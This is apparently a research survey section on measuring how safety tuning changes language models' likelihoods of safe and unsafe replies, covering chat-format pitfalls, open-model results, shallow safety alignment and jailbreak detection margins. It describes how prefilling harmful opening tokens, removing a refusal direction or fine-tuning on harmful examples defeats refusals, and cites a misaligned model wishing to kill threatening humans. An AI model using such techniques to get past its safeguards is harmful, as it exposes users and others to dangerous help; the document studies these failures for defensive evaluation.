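The fifth step guards against likelihood displacement, a fall in the likelihood of the safe reply that the shift alone would not show. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on supervised tuning, plots the per-token log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected replies separately. It finds that margin losses, which train a model to widen the gap between the two, lower the likelihood of the preferred replies. The paper also plots the likelihood of refusals after harmful and harmless prompts, a good way to detect a model that has started to refuse everything.

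The change in the safe reply's likelihood is useful by itself for checking whether further training has made a finished model less safe. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) defines the damage as the safe reply's negative log-likelihood after training minus its value before. A positive result means the reply has become less likely. As in the tuning shift, the subtraction cancels the difficulty of the example.

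### Base models without a chat format

A base model is trained mostly on ordinary text, which may not include the markers in a chat template. The researcher can deal with this in three ways, all imperfect.

Bodin and colleagues used the tuned model's template for both models. This keeps the prompt identical, but the template contains tokens unfamiliar to the base model, so some of the measured shift may come from learning the format. Another option is to use a plain layout, such as "Question:" and "Answer:", for the base model and keep the template for the tuned model. Each model then gets a suitable format, but the prompts differ. Using the plain layout for both keeps the prompt constant, though the tuned model may behave less safely there than in the format its users see.

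The marker that closes the assistant's turn can make the safe reply seem to have gained likelihood when only the marker has. Suppose the base model has never learned to use the marker and gives it a log-probability of −15 nats after any reply, while the tuned model predicts it almost perfectly. If log-probabilities are summed over tokens, the marker lowers the base model's score for both replies by 15 nats. This cancels from the log-ratio between the replies, but it inflates the measured change in each reply by about 15 nats.

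The loss does not cancel when log-probabilities are averaged per token. It lowers the mean for a 15-token refusal by 1 nat per token, but the mean for a 200-token harmful answer by only 0.075. The base model's log-ratio is therefore 0.925 nats per token too low, and the tuning shift is too high by the same amount, even if safety has not changed. One remedy is to leave the closing marker out of the mean for both models.

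Scoring every pair in two layouts shows how much the format affects the result. If the average shift is positive in one layout and negative in the other, the format has a larger effect than the tuning. Perplexity on ordinary questions with ordinary answers is another useful check, because an unusually high value suggests a formatting fault.

### Access to log-probabilities

Scoring a fixed reply requires the model's probabilities for text it did not write. Anyone who can download the model's weights and run it can get these probabilities. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial interfaces as more restrictive. Some return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each position, and others return none.

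Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, so they give no score for a reference reply, which the researcher supplies. *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, documentation from the AI chip maker FuriosaAI, describes two settings. OpenAI's standard setting, which other companies copy, returns log-probabilities for generated tokens. An extra setting from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns them for the prompt. OpenAI's older text-completion interface could return supplied text with its log-probabilities, but the company later switched this off for its instruction-tuned model.

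Newer models can be even more restrictive. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, says that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user writes that requests for log-probabilities from the GPT-5 series are expected to return an error.

If an interface lists the most likely next tokens and lets users begin the assistant's reply, a researcher could supply the reference reply one token at a time and look up each next token's probability in the list. This would work for a typical refusal, but it would often fail for a harmful answer under a tuned model, because the list leaves out tokens that tuning made very unlikely. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the version of a commercial model that existed before safety tuning.

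Raza and colleagues recommend using generated text instead when log-probabilities are unavailable. They also recommend recording the change of method and keeping the two kinds of results separate, because the same model can score differently under each method. In practice, before-and-after comparisons of fixed replies use models with open weights.

### Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3

Belo and colleagues published such a comparison in October 2025. Their paper is about CALM, a method that edits a model's internal representations to suppress harmful content, but only its results for the unmodified models appear here. The pairs come from a public dataset, called Harmful Q&A in the paper, in which each harmful prompt has one reply that complies and one that refuses or objects. All the reported unsafe win rates correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 990, so sampling error alone should be no more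 than about 1.6 percentage points.

The three families are Meta's Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. "Instruct" versions have had instruction training and safety tuning. "Refusal removed" versions are tuned models in which someone has neutralised the direction in the internal representations associated with refusing. The last column below is an approximate safe-unsafe log-ratio per token, calculated as log(unsafe perplexity / safe perplexity).

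| Model | Safe perplexity | Unsafe perplexity | Unsafe win rate | Log-ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained | 5.25 | 3.92 | 77.88% | −0.29 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 3.90 | 5.85 | 22.42% | +0.41 |
| Llama 3, refusal removed | 5.47 | 6.03 | 46.16% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained | 4.35 | 3.94 | 62.22% | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 3.66 | 6.36 | 12.12% | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2, refusal removed | 6.67 | 6.62 | 51.21% | −0.01 |
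| Phi-3, instruct | 2.27 | 5.16 | 4.85% | +0.82 |
| Phi-3, refusal removed | 9.32 | 6.12 | 74.75% | −0.42 |

The unsafe reply was more predictable than the safe one for 78% of the prompts with the pretrained Llama 3 and for 22% with the instruct version. The log-ratio rose from −0.29 to +0.41 nats per token, a tuning shift of 0.70. The log-likelihood of the safe replies rose by 0.30 nats per token, and that of the unsafe ones fell by 0.40. Gemma 2 shows a similar shift of 0.65 nats, with 0.17 from the safe replies and 0.48 from the unsafe ones. The tuning shift cannot be calculated for Phi-3 because the comparison includes no pretrained version.

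These conversions are approximate because the log of a mean perplexity is not a mean log-likelihood. For example, two replies with perplexities of 2 and 8 have a mean perplexity of 5, whose log is 1.61, but the mean of their logs is 1.39. The error is larger when the perplexities vary more, and tuning made the perplexity of Llama 3's unsafe replies vary much more. If the perplexities roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the standard deviations in the paper imply log-ratios of about −0.30 and +0.31, and a shift of 0.61 instead of 0.70. A researcher with the individual scores can avoid this error by taking logs before averaging. The unsafe win rate needs no correction because it compares the two replies to each prompt before averaging across prompts.

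The refusal-removed models show why the change in each reply's likelihood matters. Removing refusal from instruct Llama 3 doubled its unsafe win rate because the safe replies lost 0.34 nats per token. The unsafe replies also became slightly less likely, with perplexity rising from 5.85 to 6.03. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 follow the same pattern, with losses of 0.60 and 1.41 nats per token for the safe replies and 0.04 and 0.17 for the unsafe ones. A model that no longer refuses can shift probability from refusals to harmful answers in other wordings, which a single reference reply does not cover.

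### The reversal on a second dataset

Belo and colleagues repeated the test on a dataset they call Harmful Chat, which has several safe and several unsafe conversations for each question. They averaged the perplexities of the safe conversations and those of the unsafe ones, then compared the two averages. They left out the pretrained models because the data is modeled on conversations with a chat assistant.

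| Model | Win rate, Harmful Q&A | Win rate, Harmful Chat | Safe perplexity, Harmful Chat | Unsafe perplexity, Harmful Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruct | 22.42% | 3.42% | 3.51 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3, refusal removed | 46.16% | 12.40% | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Phi-3, instruct | 4.85% | 0.00% | 2.02 | 2.97 |
| Phi-3, refusal removed | 74.75% | 5.78% | 2.44 | 3.13 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 12.12% | 99.63% | 28.16 | 13.65 |

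Instruct Gemma 2 goes from one of the safest results to the worst possible one, or close to it. A difference in model size is unlikely to explain the change, because both rows are almost certainly the 2-billion-parameter model. Belo and colleagues also used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and their perplexity tables do not give the size, but they list pretrained and refusal-removed versions only for the smaller model and use the larger one to illustrate how CALM's internal concepts work. On Harmful Chat, the refusal-removed Gemma has perplexities of 31.62 and 14.40, close to those of the instruct version, which suggests that the two are the same size.

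Gemma seems to have had trouble processing the conversations at all. Its safe perplexity is almost eight times higher on the conversations than on the replies in Harmful Q&A, and its unsafe perplexity is about twice as high, while Llama 3 and Phi-3 have lower perplexity on the conversations. A real preference for harmful conversations is an unlikely explanation, because removing refusal barely changed the result. It should have changed considerably if it reflected the model's willingness to refuse.

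Gemma's high perplexities could come from incorrect turn markers, a missing start-of-text token, or a software fault that appears only with long inputs. Such a fault need not affect safe and unsafe conversations equally. If each badly marked turn lowers the likelihood, the effect will be largest in conversations with many short turns, whatever they are about. Belo and colleagues excluded Gemma from their summary of this dataset because of its high perplexities, but did not identify a cause. Scoring harmless conversations in the same format would help to identify it, because a perplexity near 28 on those as well would point to a fault in the format or the software.

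Phi-3 without refusal has an unsafe win rate of 75% on one dataset and 6% on the other, so its apparent safety depends almost entirely on the choice of texts. The win rates on Harmful Chat are so extreme partly because several conversations are averaged for each question. Averaging removes much of the variation between texts, so even a modest difference in perplexity has the same sign for nearly every question. For instruct Phi-3, the log-ratio per token is smaller on the conversations than on the other dataset (0.39 nats against 0.82), yet the win rate falls to zero. Win rates from datasets with different amounts of averaging are therefore not comparable.

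### Comparison with the models' own replies

Belo and colleagues also had the models answer the prompts in Harmful Q&A and used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to judge whether each reply was harmless. The table orders the eight unmodified models by unsafe win rate.

| Model | Unsafe win rate | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, instruct | 4.85% | 411 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 12.12% | 164 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 22.42% | 60 |
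| Llama 3, refusal removed | 46.16% | 27 |
| Gemma 2, refusal removed | 51.21% | 9 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained | 62.22% | 33 |
| Phi-3, refusal removed | 74.75% | 43 |
| Llama 3, pretrained | 77.88% | 21 |

The three instruct models rank above the other five on both measures, and in the same order. The rank correlation is about 0.71 across all eight models, where 1 would mean identical orders, but −0.2 among the five that are not instruct versions. In this small set, the win rate separates models with working safety tuning from those without it, but it does not indicate which of the models without it gave more harmless replies.

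Some of the disagreement may come from the judge. Belo and colleagues caution that language models used as judges have biases and may not agree with people, who also differ over what counts as harmless. They also note that few replies counted as harmless even though a separate toxicity detector flagged very few as toxic. The two results can both be correct, since polite instructions for a crime are harmful without being toxic, but the researchers accept that the discrepancy could raise doubts about the evaluation.

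The counts for Llama 3 give further reason for doubt. If the judge rated one reply to each of the 990 prompts, it rated only 6% of the instruct version's replies harmless. But Zhang and colleagues found that half of the same model's replies to a different set of 1,000 harmful prompts began with the same stock refusal. On a third dataset, of 500 harmful instructions, Belo and colleagues' judge rated 4 replies from instruct Llama 3 harmless and 26 from the version without refusal, though the instruct version would be expected to give more harmless replies. The judge may not have counted bare refusals as harmless, or the prompt format may have weakened the model's refusals.

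Pretrained models are also hard to judge because they often ramble or drift off topic instead of answering. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent replies from fine-tuned models and calls their safety labels unreliable. Incoherent text offers no usable help with a crime, but it is not a refusal either. Fixed texts and sampled replies can also disagree when the judge makes no mistakes, so these counts cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from the judge's errors.

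### Separating safety tuning from other training

More fundamentally, no comparison so far between a pretrained and an instruct model isolates the effect of safety tuning. Instruction training also teaches a model to answer questions, keep to a format and write in an assistant's style, which all change the likelihood of the reference replies. The shift of 0.70 nats per token in Llama 3 therefore reflects everything Meta changed between the two versions.

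The cleanest control is a second model that the developer trains in the same way on the same data, minus the safety examples. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained one for Tülu 3, its family of models with public training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that leaving out the safety data lowered the average safety score and left most other skills roughly the same. The two models therefore differ mainly in safety, as they should for a good control. Ai2 released the control publicly as *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, so anyone can score texts with it.

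With a twin, the tuning shift splits into two parts:

R(tuned) − R(base) = [R(twin) − R(base)] + [R(tuned) − R(twin)]

Suppose the log-ratio is −40 nats under the base model, −10 under the twin and +25 under the tuned model. The tuning shift is then 65 nats, of which 30 come from general instruction training and 35 from adding the safety examples. The twin also solves the chat-format problem, because it has learned the same template and closing marker as the tuned model.

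In October 2026, Bodin and colleagues scored replies under the supervised-tuned Tülu 3 8B, its twin and the Llama 3.1 8B base model that both started from. They scored single replies instead of safe-unsafe pairs because they wanted to identify replies that had been in the training data. For each reply, they took the mean log-likelihood per token under the tuned model and subtracted the mean under either the base model or the twin. The results for refusals show how much the choice between those two matters. These results are in standard deviations from the average of all the refusals, so a negative number means that a group gained less likelihood than average, but not necessarily that it lost any.

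| Source of the refusals | In Tülu 3's training data | Gain over the base model | Gain over the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | +0.76 | +0.72 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | +0.53 | +0.57 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | +0.48 | +0.28 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | −1.11 | −1.00 |
| HH-RLHF | No | −1.40 | −1.23 |

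The refusals from Do-Not-Answer, which GPT-4 wrote, gained almost as much as refusals in Tülu 3's training data when measured from the base model, but their gain was only average when measured from the twin. Training on general instruction data had probably already made the model more likely to write in a similar style, and a comparison with the base model would have attributed the resulting gain to safety tuning.

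The twin also distinguished refusals in the training data from other refusals better than the base model did. A refusal from the training data scored higher than one from elsewhere 94% of the time with the twin as the starting point, and 85% with the base model. Ranking refusals by length alone gave 81%. When Bodin and colleagues adjusted for the lengths of reply and prompt, how well the text compressed and whether it opened with a refusal, the results for both starting points fell to about 77%. The twin's advantage therefore came from these surface features, which suggests that the safety data taught the model a particular form of refusal. Using a twin removes the effects of general training, but researchers still have to vary the wording of the safe reply to learn whether tuning favoured refusing in general or only refusing in a familiar way.

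A twin trained without the safety data is an imperfect control. The three safety datasets supplied about 111,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 training prompts, so leaving them out also reduced the amount of training by about 12%. The remaining data may contain some refusals, which would give the twin a little safety tuning too. The comparison also covers only supervised tuning, and the finished Tülu 3 had further training after that stage.

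Removing refusal from a finished model is much easier because it requires no retraining, but the result is a poor substitute for the model its developer would have had without safety data. In Belo and colleagues' results, removing refusal raised Phi-3's safe perplexity from 2.27 to 9.32, higher than that of either pretrained model.

### When later training weakens safety

The same measurement can also be used to compare a safe model with a version of it that has lost some of its safety. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compared the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before and after further training on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that this narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The paper argues that the model loses what its instruction training had taught it and returns to the habits of the pretrained model, rather than learning new bad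 behaviour.

One example fits this account well. The prompt asks the model for a wish, and in the prewritten reply the assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model gave this reply a much lower probability than the pretrained model did, while the copy trained on insecure code gave it about the same probability as the pretrained model.

Averages over whole datasets are less clear. The table gives the change in mean log-likelihood, in nats, at each stage of training.

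| Replies | Pretrained to instruct | Instruct to insecure-code copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | −64 | +71 |
| Implicitly toxic remarks | −72 | +86 |
| Insecure code | −56 | +87 |
| Ordinary code | −33 | +52 |
| Short factual answers | −34 | +44 |
| Ordinary helpful answers | −47 | +60 |

After the narrow training, the average log-likelihood of compliance with harmful requests rose by 71 nats, and that of ordinary helpful answers rose by 60 nats. In proportion to the instruct model's log-likelihoods, these gains are 30% and 32% respectively. The paper reports no significant difference between the aligned and misaligned datasets. These averages support the claim that the model moved back towards its pretrained state, but they do not show that it lost safety in particular.

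The harmful and ordinary replies are not matched pairs either, so subtracting one average from the other would not give a safe-unsafe log-ratio. The paper's appendix describes a set of refusals to the same harmful requests, but its table of log-likelihoods omits them. The harmful answers come from the dataset that Belo and colleagues used with Llama 3. Instruction training made these answers less likely in both Llama 3 and Qwen. In Llama 3, the refusals also became more likely during that training, which is the evidence that the change favoured safe replies. Scoring the refusals under all three Qwen models would show whether they became more likely during instruction training and less likely again after the training on insecure code.

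## Finding which tokens carry the shift

The tuning shift is a single number for a pair of replies, but because a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, a researcher can also see where in each reply the change occurred. This matters for safety because if tuning changed only the opening words, anything that gets the model past them may bring back the base model's behaviour.

### One term per token

For an unsafe reply u of n tokens, the change in log-likelihood from the base model to the tuned model splits into n terms:

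log p_tuned(u | x) − log p_base(u | x) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

dₜ = log p_tuned(uₜ | x, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁) − log p_base(uₜ | x, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

Scoring the replies already produces these probabilities, so splitting the shift by token needs no extra computation. Each reply has its own per-token terms, and the tuning shift is the sum for the safe reply minus the sum for the unsafe reply. The two sets of terms need separate plots because the fifth token of a refusal does not correspond to the fifth token of a harmful answer.

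The table gives made-up probabilities for the start of a harmful answer to the question about embezzlement.

| Token | Base probability | Tuned probability | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| create | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| fake | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| vendor | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | −7.43 |

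"Sure" accounts for 93% of the total. If the answer continues for another 194 tokens whose changes average zero, the mean over all 200 tokens is diluted to −0.037, as described earlier. With independent scatter of 0.3 nats per token, that mean has a standard error of about 0.02, so the fall is hard to tell from noise. The fall of 6.91 at "Sure" is easy to detect because it is about 23 times the per-token scatter.

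The sum can also mislead because small changes add up over many tokens. If a general change of style lowered the log-probability of each of the last 194 tokens by 0.05 nats, the sum would fall by 9.7 nats, more than the fall at "Sure". A plot of the separate terms distinguishes one large drop at the start from a long run of small ones.

Each term depends on the tokens before it, so the small change at "fake" means that tuning has done little to stop the model from continuing once it has written "Sure, create a". Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which tuning reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the rest of the answer with a probability of 1 given that token. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, so its log-likelihood looks perfectly safe, but the model will still produce the rest if someone supplies the first token.

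### KL divergence at each position

The term dₜ uses only the probability of the token that appears in the scored reply. The KL divergence at a position compares the two models' entire next-token distributions. For position k of a fixed reply y, it is

D_k = Σ_v p_tuned(v | x, y₁, …, y_k₋₁) × log [p_tuned(v | x, y₁, …, y_k₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, y_k₋₁)]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05, "Sure" 0.10 and everything else 0.85, while the tuned model gives them 0.95, 0.0001 and 0.0499. If all the other tokens count as one group, the divergence is about 2.7 nats. Nearly all of it comes from "I". "Sure" adds almost nothing, despite its fall of 6.91 nats, because the tuned model hardly ever chooses it.

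The divergence therefore captures a rise in the probability of refusal words even where the scored text contains a different word. Like the divergence between whole replies, it does not show whether a change favoured safety.

If a researcher samples replies from the tuned model, the divergences at each position add up, on average, to the KL divergence between whole replies, which some estimators use. This does not hold along a fixed harmful answer, which the tuned model would rarely write. There, D_k measures how much the two models' next-token distributions differ after the first k − 1 tokens of that answer.

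### The shallow-tuning measurements of 2024

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues plotted this divergence between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a jailbroken copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of their 330 harmful instructions, then computed D_k at each token of those answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They concluded that tuning had mostly affected the opening of the reply, and called this shallow safety alignment.

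Their explanation starts with the training data. People who write example replies for supervised tuning have no reason to write one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what comes after such an opening. The chat models did open very uniformly, with Llama-2-7B-Chat beginning with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions and Gemma with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

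Even a pretrained model looks safe when its reply opens this way. When the researchers forced the pretrained models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a text that begins with a refusal usually continues.

The curve might fall only because text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, which could make two models agree about the later tokens of an answer however they were trained. A further experiment by Qi and colleagues counts against this explanation. They continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal, together with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Along the same harmful answers, the divergence from the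 pretrained model rose to a much higher level at later positions. Training could therefore make the models differ much more at those positions than the original tuning had.

The extra training also changed the model's behaviour. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful reply after prefilling, in which the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original chat model | After the extra training |
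|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

With no tokens supplied, the original model's rate was near zero. Supplying five tokens was enough to undo much of its safety tuning, which is consistent with its low divergence at later positions.

Further training also damaged safety most at the opening of the reply. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its next-token distributions changed most at the earliest positions. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the distributions at the first five positions close to the original and left later positions almost free. The final rate of harmful replies was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is stronger evidence than the curve because it shows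 the effect of limiting changes to the first few tokens' distributions.

As with Llama 3, comparing a pretrained model with its chat version does not isolate the effect of safety tuning, so part of the early divergence could reflect how an assistant opens its replies on any subject. The prefilling results do not depend on this comparison, since they come from the chat model alone.

### Sustained divergence in reasoning models

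Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some developers now train that reasoning for safety as well. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. After a short round of supervised tuning, reinforcement learning rewards the model for identifying the risk in a request, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. These rewards apply to the whole response, so the model can't earn them just by refusing in the first few words.

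Sun and colleagues computed the same divergence at each position and found that it was high and sustained on safety data but stayed low on general data. A general change of style would have raised it on both, so the contrast supports a claim about safety that a curve for harmful answers alone could not. They also started from a model closer to the finished one, comparing a reasoning model before and after safety training, so ordinary chat tuning does not contribute to the difference. However, the low divergence on general data is partly by design, because the method also trains on reasoning tasks and removes the part of each safety update that would harm performance on them.

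The result is compatible with the one from 2024, and the two may concern different properties. Qi and colleagues scored harmful answers from an outside model, so the later positions in their data show whether tuning still has an effect after the reply has begun to comply. Sun and colleagues average over responses in a dataset but do not specify who wrote them. If the safety-trained model wrote them, the later positions contain careful reasoning about risk in a style that the starting model seldom uses, and the divergence would stay high simply because that style continues to the end. A model could produce that curve and still continue a harmful answer that someone else had started.

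The average at position k includes only responses with at least k tokens, so the right-hand end of the curve covers only the longest responses, which may come from a particular kind of prompt.

The behavioural results suggest a real improvement. On one benchmark that also grades reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. To compare depth with the 2024 models directly, a researcher would score fixed harmful responses, including harmful reasoning, under the reasoning model with and without safety training, then prefill the safety-trained version with the same text to see whether it recovers.

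### Scores read from the first token

If most of the change is in the opening, researchers might score only the first token. *GradShield* (May 2026) does this with the score mentioned earlier, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". It tracked this score while training three chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 harmful examples. In all three, the score began to drop when the rate of harmful replies began to rise. "Sure" replaced "I" as the most likely first token for nearly every harmful prompt, within 10 to 15 steps for the two newer models and 20 to 25 for Llama-2. The score fell clearly during training on a single harmful example but stayed fairly stable during training on a single harmless one.

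The two measurements overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *GradShield* counts a reply as harmful when it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A model that stops opening with "I cannot" will tend to do worse on both measures, whatever it writes next. A separate rating by GPT-4.1, on a scale from 1 to 5, gives some evidence that the model was harmful by the end of training. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a mixture of 1,000 ordinary and 100 harmful examples, the keyword count classed 98% of its replies as harmful, and the average rating was 4.96.

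The score was also useful for filtering training data. The method estimates how much each training example would lower the score and removes those that would lower it most. Filtering the same mixture this way cut the rate of harmful replies from 98% to 1%.

Even so, a fixed pair of words can mislead, because "I" begins both "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that". Suppose 10% of a model's replies are refusals that start with "I", 50% are compliant replies that start with "I", and 1% start with "Sure". The score is log(0.60/0.01), or 4.1 nats in favour of safety, although five in six replies that start with "I" comply. *GradShield* tests a version of this problem by rewriting its harmful training examples to begin with "I can help with this." The logit of "Sure" still rose considerably during training, and the method kept the rate of harmful replies to 7%, against 100% without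 it. The word pair therefore detected more than the literal opening of the training data, at least in a model that used to begin its refusals with "I" and had "Sure" as its usual alternative.

Other models may use neither word. If "I" has a probability of 0.002 and "Sure" 0.0001, the score is 3.0 nats, but the two words begin only about 0.2% of the model's replies. This could easily happen with a model that opens with reasoning, or with one trained to give partial help. Refusal wording also changes between generations; apologies, for example, declined between 2024 and 2026. Reporting the combined probability of the two words next to the score would show when the score is no longer relevant.

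### Following a margin through the reply

A longer word list, applied at every step, avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (May 2026) tracked a margin between compliance and refusal while models wrote their replies. Their lists contain 21 words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "Certainly" and "Step 1", and 26 typical of refusal, such as "I cannot" and "illegal". At each step they average the ten highest token logits in each list and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. A positive margin favours compliance, which is the opposite of the sign convention in *GradShield*. The softmax denominator cancels here too, so the margin equals the difference between average log-probabilities.

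The margin, found by subtracting one average from the other, predicted which jailbreaks succeeded much better than the refusal average alone. The two averages rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.979, mostly because the overall scale of the logits changes from step to step.

Park and colleagues tested four chat models against three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations. A classifier judged 39.6% of the 720 replies harmful. In failed jailbreaks, the margin usually turned towards refusal early, while in successful ones it did so late or never. Park and colleagues summarised this separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table compares the pooled AUC for all 720 replies with the average of the AUCs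 for the 12 combinations.

| Measure | AUC, all replies pooled | AUC, average of 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Step at which refusal first leads | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Mean margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Margin before the reply starts | 0.680 | 0.705 |

The step at which refusal first leads is the best measure on the pooled data but the worst within individual combinations of model and jailbreak. On pooled data, a measure can score higher by distinguishing vulnerable combinations from resistant ones, which is a different task from distinguishing harmful replies from safe ones. Scores also vary widely between combinations. For the first measure, they range from 0.519, which is close to chance, for Qwen2.5 under one type of attack to 0.987 for Llama-3.1 under the same type, though the higher figure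 is based on only five successful jailbreaks. Within combinations, the mean over the whole reply does best, which suggests that the later tokens carried some information that the opening lacked.

The choice of words on the lists could still affect the results. Park and colleagues reran the analysis with five versions of the lists on 60 prompts, all with Llama-3.1 under one type of attack. No version changed the AUC by more than 0.018, and a list of five entries did about as well as the full one. But few of those jailbreaks succeeded, and Park and colleagues call the rerun a sanity check. It did not include Qwen, where the fixed lists performed worst.

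The margin also depends on the form of the prompt. The researchers built a safeguard that stops a reply if the margin does not favor refusal within five tokens. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and never stopped a plainly worded harmless request, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same elaborate format as the jailbreaks.

These measurements describe one tuned model as it writes, so they do not show what tuning changed. To measure the change, a researcher would compute the margin along the same text under both the base model and the tuned model, then subtract one from the other. If each model wrote its own reply, the two margins would soon refer to different sentences.

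### KL divergence as a separator of safe and unsafe replies

A tuned model's divergence from its starting model might also help to separate its safe replies from its unsafe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this on small models that had learned to reason about safety from examples written by stronger reasoning models. They compared the distributions of several scores for safe and unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts. Perplexity did not separate the two groups. Mean KL divergence per token from the starting model partly separated them, and tended to be lower for unsafe replies. The researchers infer that such a model's unsafe replies come from earlier behavior that its safety training did not change.

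Perplexity failed here, although safe and unsafe reference replies differed clearly in Llama 3 and Phi-3. Those reference replies were fixed, so one of them could be far from anything the model would write. In this case the model wrote every reply itself, and a model's own samples are usually fairly predictable to it. *Safety Instincts* did find refusals more predictable than harmful answers among models' own replies, but those models had learned a few short templates, and long reasoning about a policy varies much more.

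Pathmanathan and Huang then used each score to choose one of eight sampled replies, and compared the rate of harmful replies with the rate for a single sample. The table gives the relative reduction on three sets of jailbreak prompts, so a negative number means more replies were harmful.

| Score and type of model | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, after supervised tuning | −26.2% | −31.8% | −8.0% |
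| Mean KL, after supervised tuning | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% |
| Mean KL, after reinforcement learning | −14.2% | −11.4% | 24.8% |
| Mean KL, ordinary instruction tuning | −1.0% | 0.0% | −2.0% |

Choosing replies by mean KL helped after supervised tuning, gave mixed results after reinforcement learning, and did not help models with ordinary instruction tuning. After supervised tuning, it also lowered scores by 30% on tests of mathematics and 36% on tests of general knowledge. These drops are understandable, since a reply far from what the starting model would usually produce is not necessarily better, and much of the tuned model's ability comes from the starting model.

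The researchers attribute the weak separation to averaging. Only some tokens determine whether a reply is safe, and the mean gives every token the same weight, so the rest add noise. Their formula even includes the tokens of the prompt, which can be long in a jailbreak. The same dilution occurs in the 200-token example, but the remedy is less obvious here because the decisive tokens in a long chain of reasoning could be almost anywhere, whereas with the models of 2024 a researcher could have concentrated on the first few positions. Pathmanathan and Huang instead compared the two models' internal representations at the final token, which reduced harmful replies more than mean KL did, with less loss of general ability.

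### The least change that safety requires

A KL divergence is easier to interpret next to the smallest value that could have made the model safe. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, give an exact formula. Let α be the probability that the starting model p gives a safe reply to a prompt, and let p⁺ be the distribution obtained by discarding p's unsafe replies and dividing the probabilities of the rest by α. For any model r that gives only safe replies to the prompt,

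KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

For a safe reply, p equals α × p⁺, so log(r/p) equals −log α + log(r/p⁺). Averaging over replies from r gives the formula. The formula's last term is never negative, so a model that is wholly safe on a prompt has a KL divergence from p of at least −log α nats, and only p⁺ achieves that minimum.

The minimum is 0.11 nats if α is 0.9, 0.92 nats if α is 0.4, and 4.6 nats if α is 0.01. Anything above the minimum reflects changes that safety did not require, such as a new format or a preferred refusal. For example, the fixed 15-token refusal discussed earlier had a log-likelihood of about −101 nats under a pretrained model, so a model that always gave that refusal would diverge from its starting point by about 101 nats. If α were 0.4, safety would account for less than 1% of that divergence.

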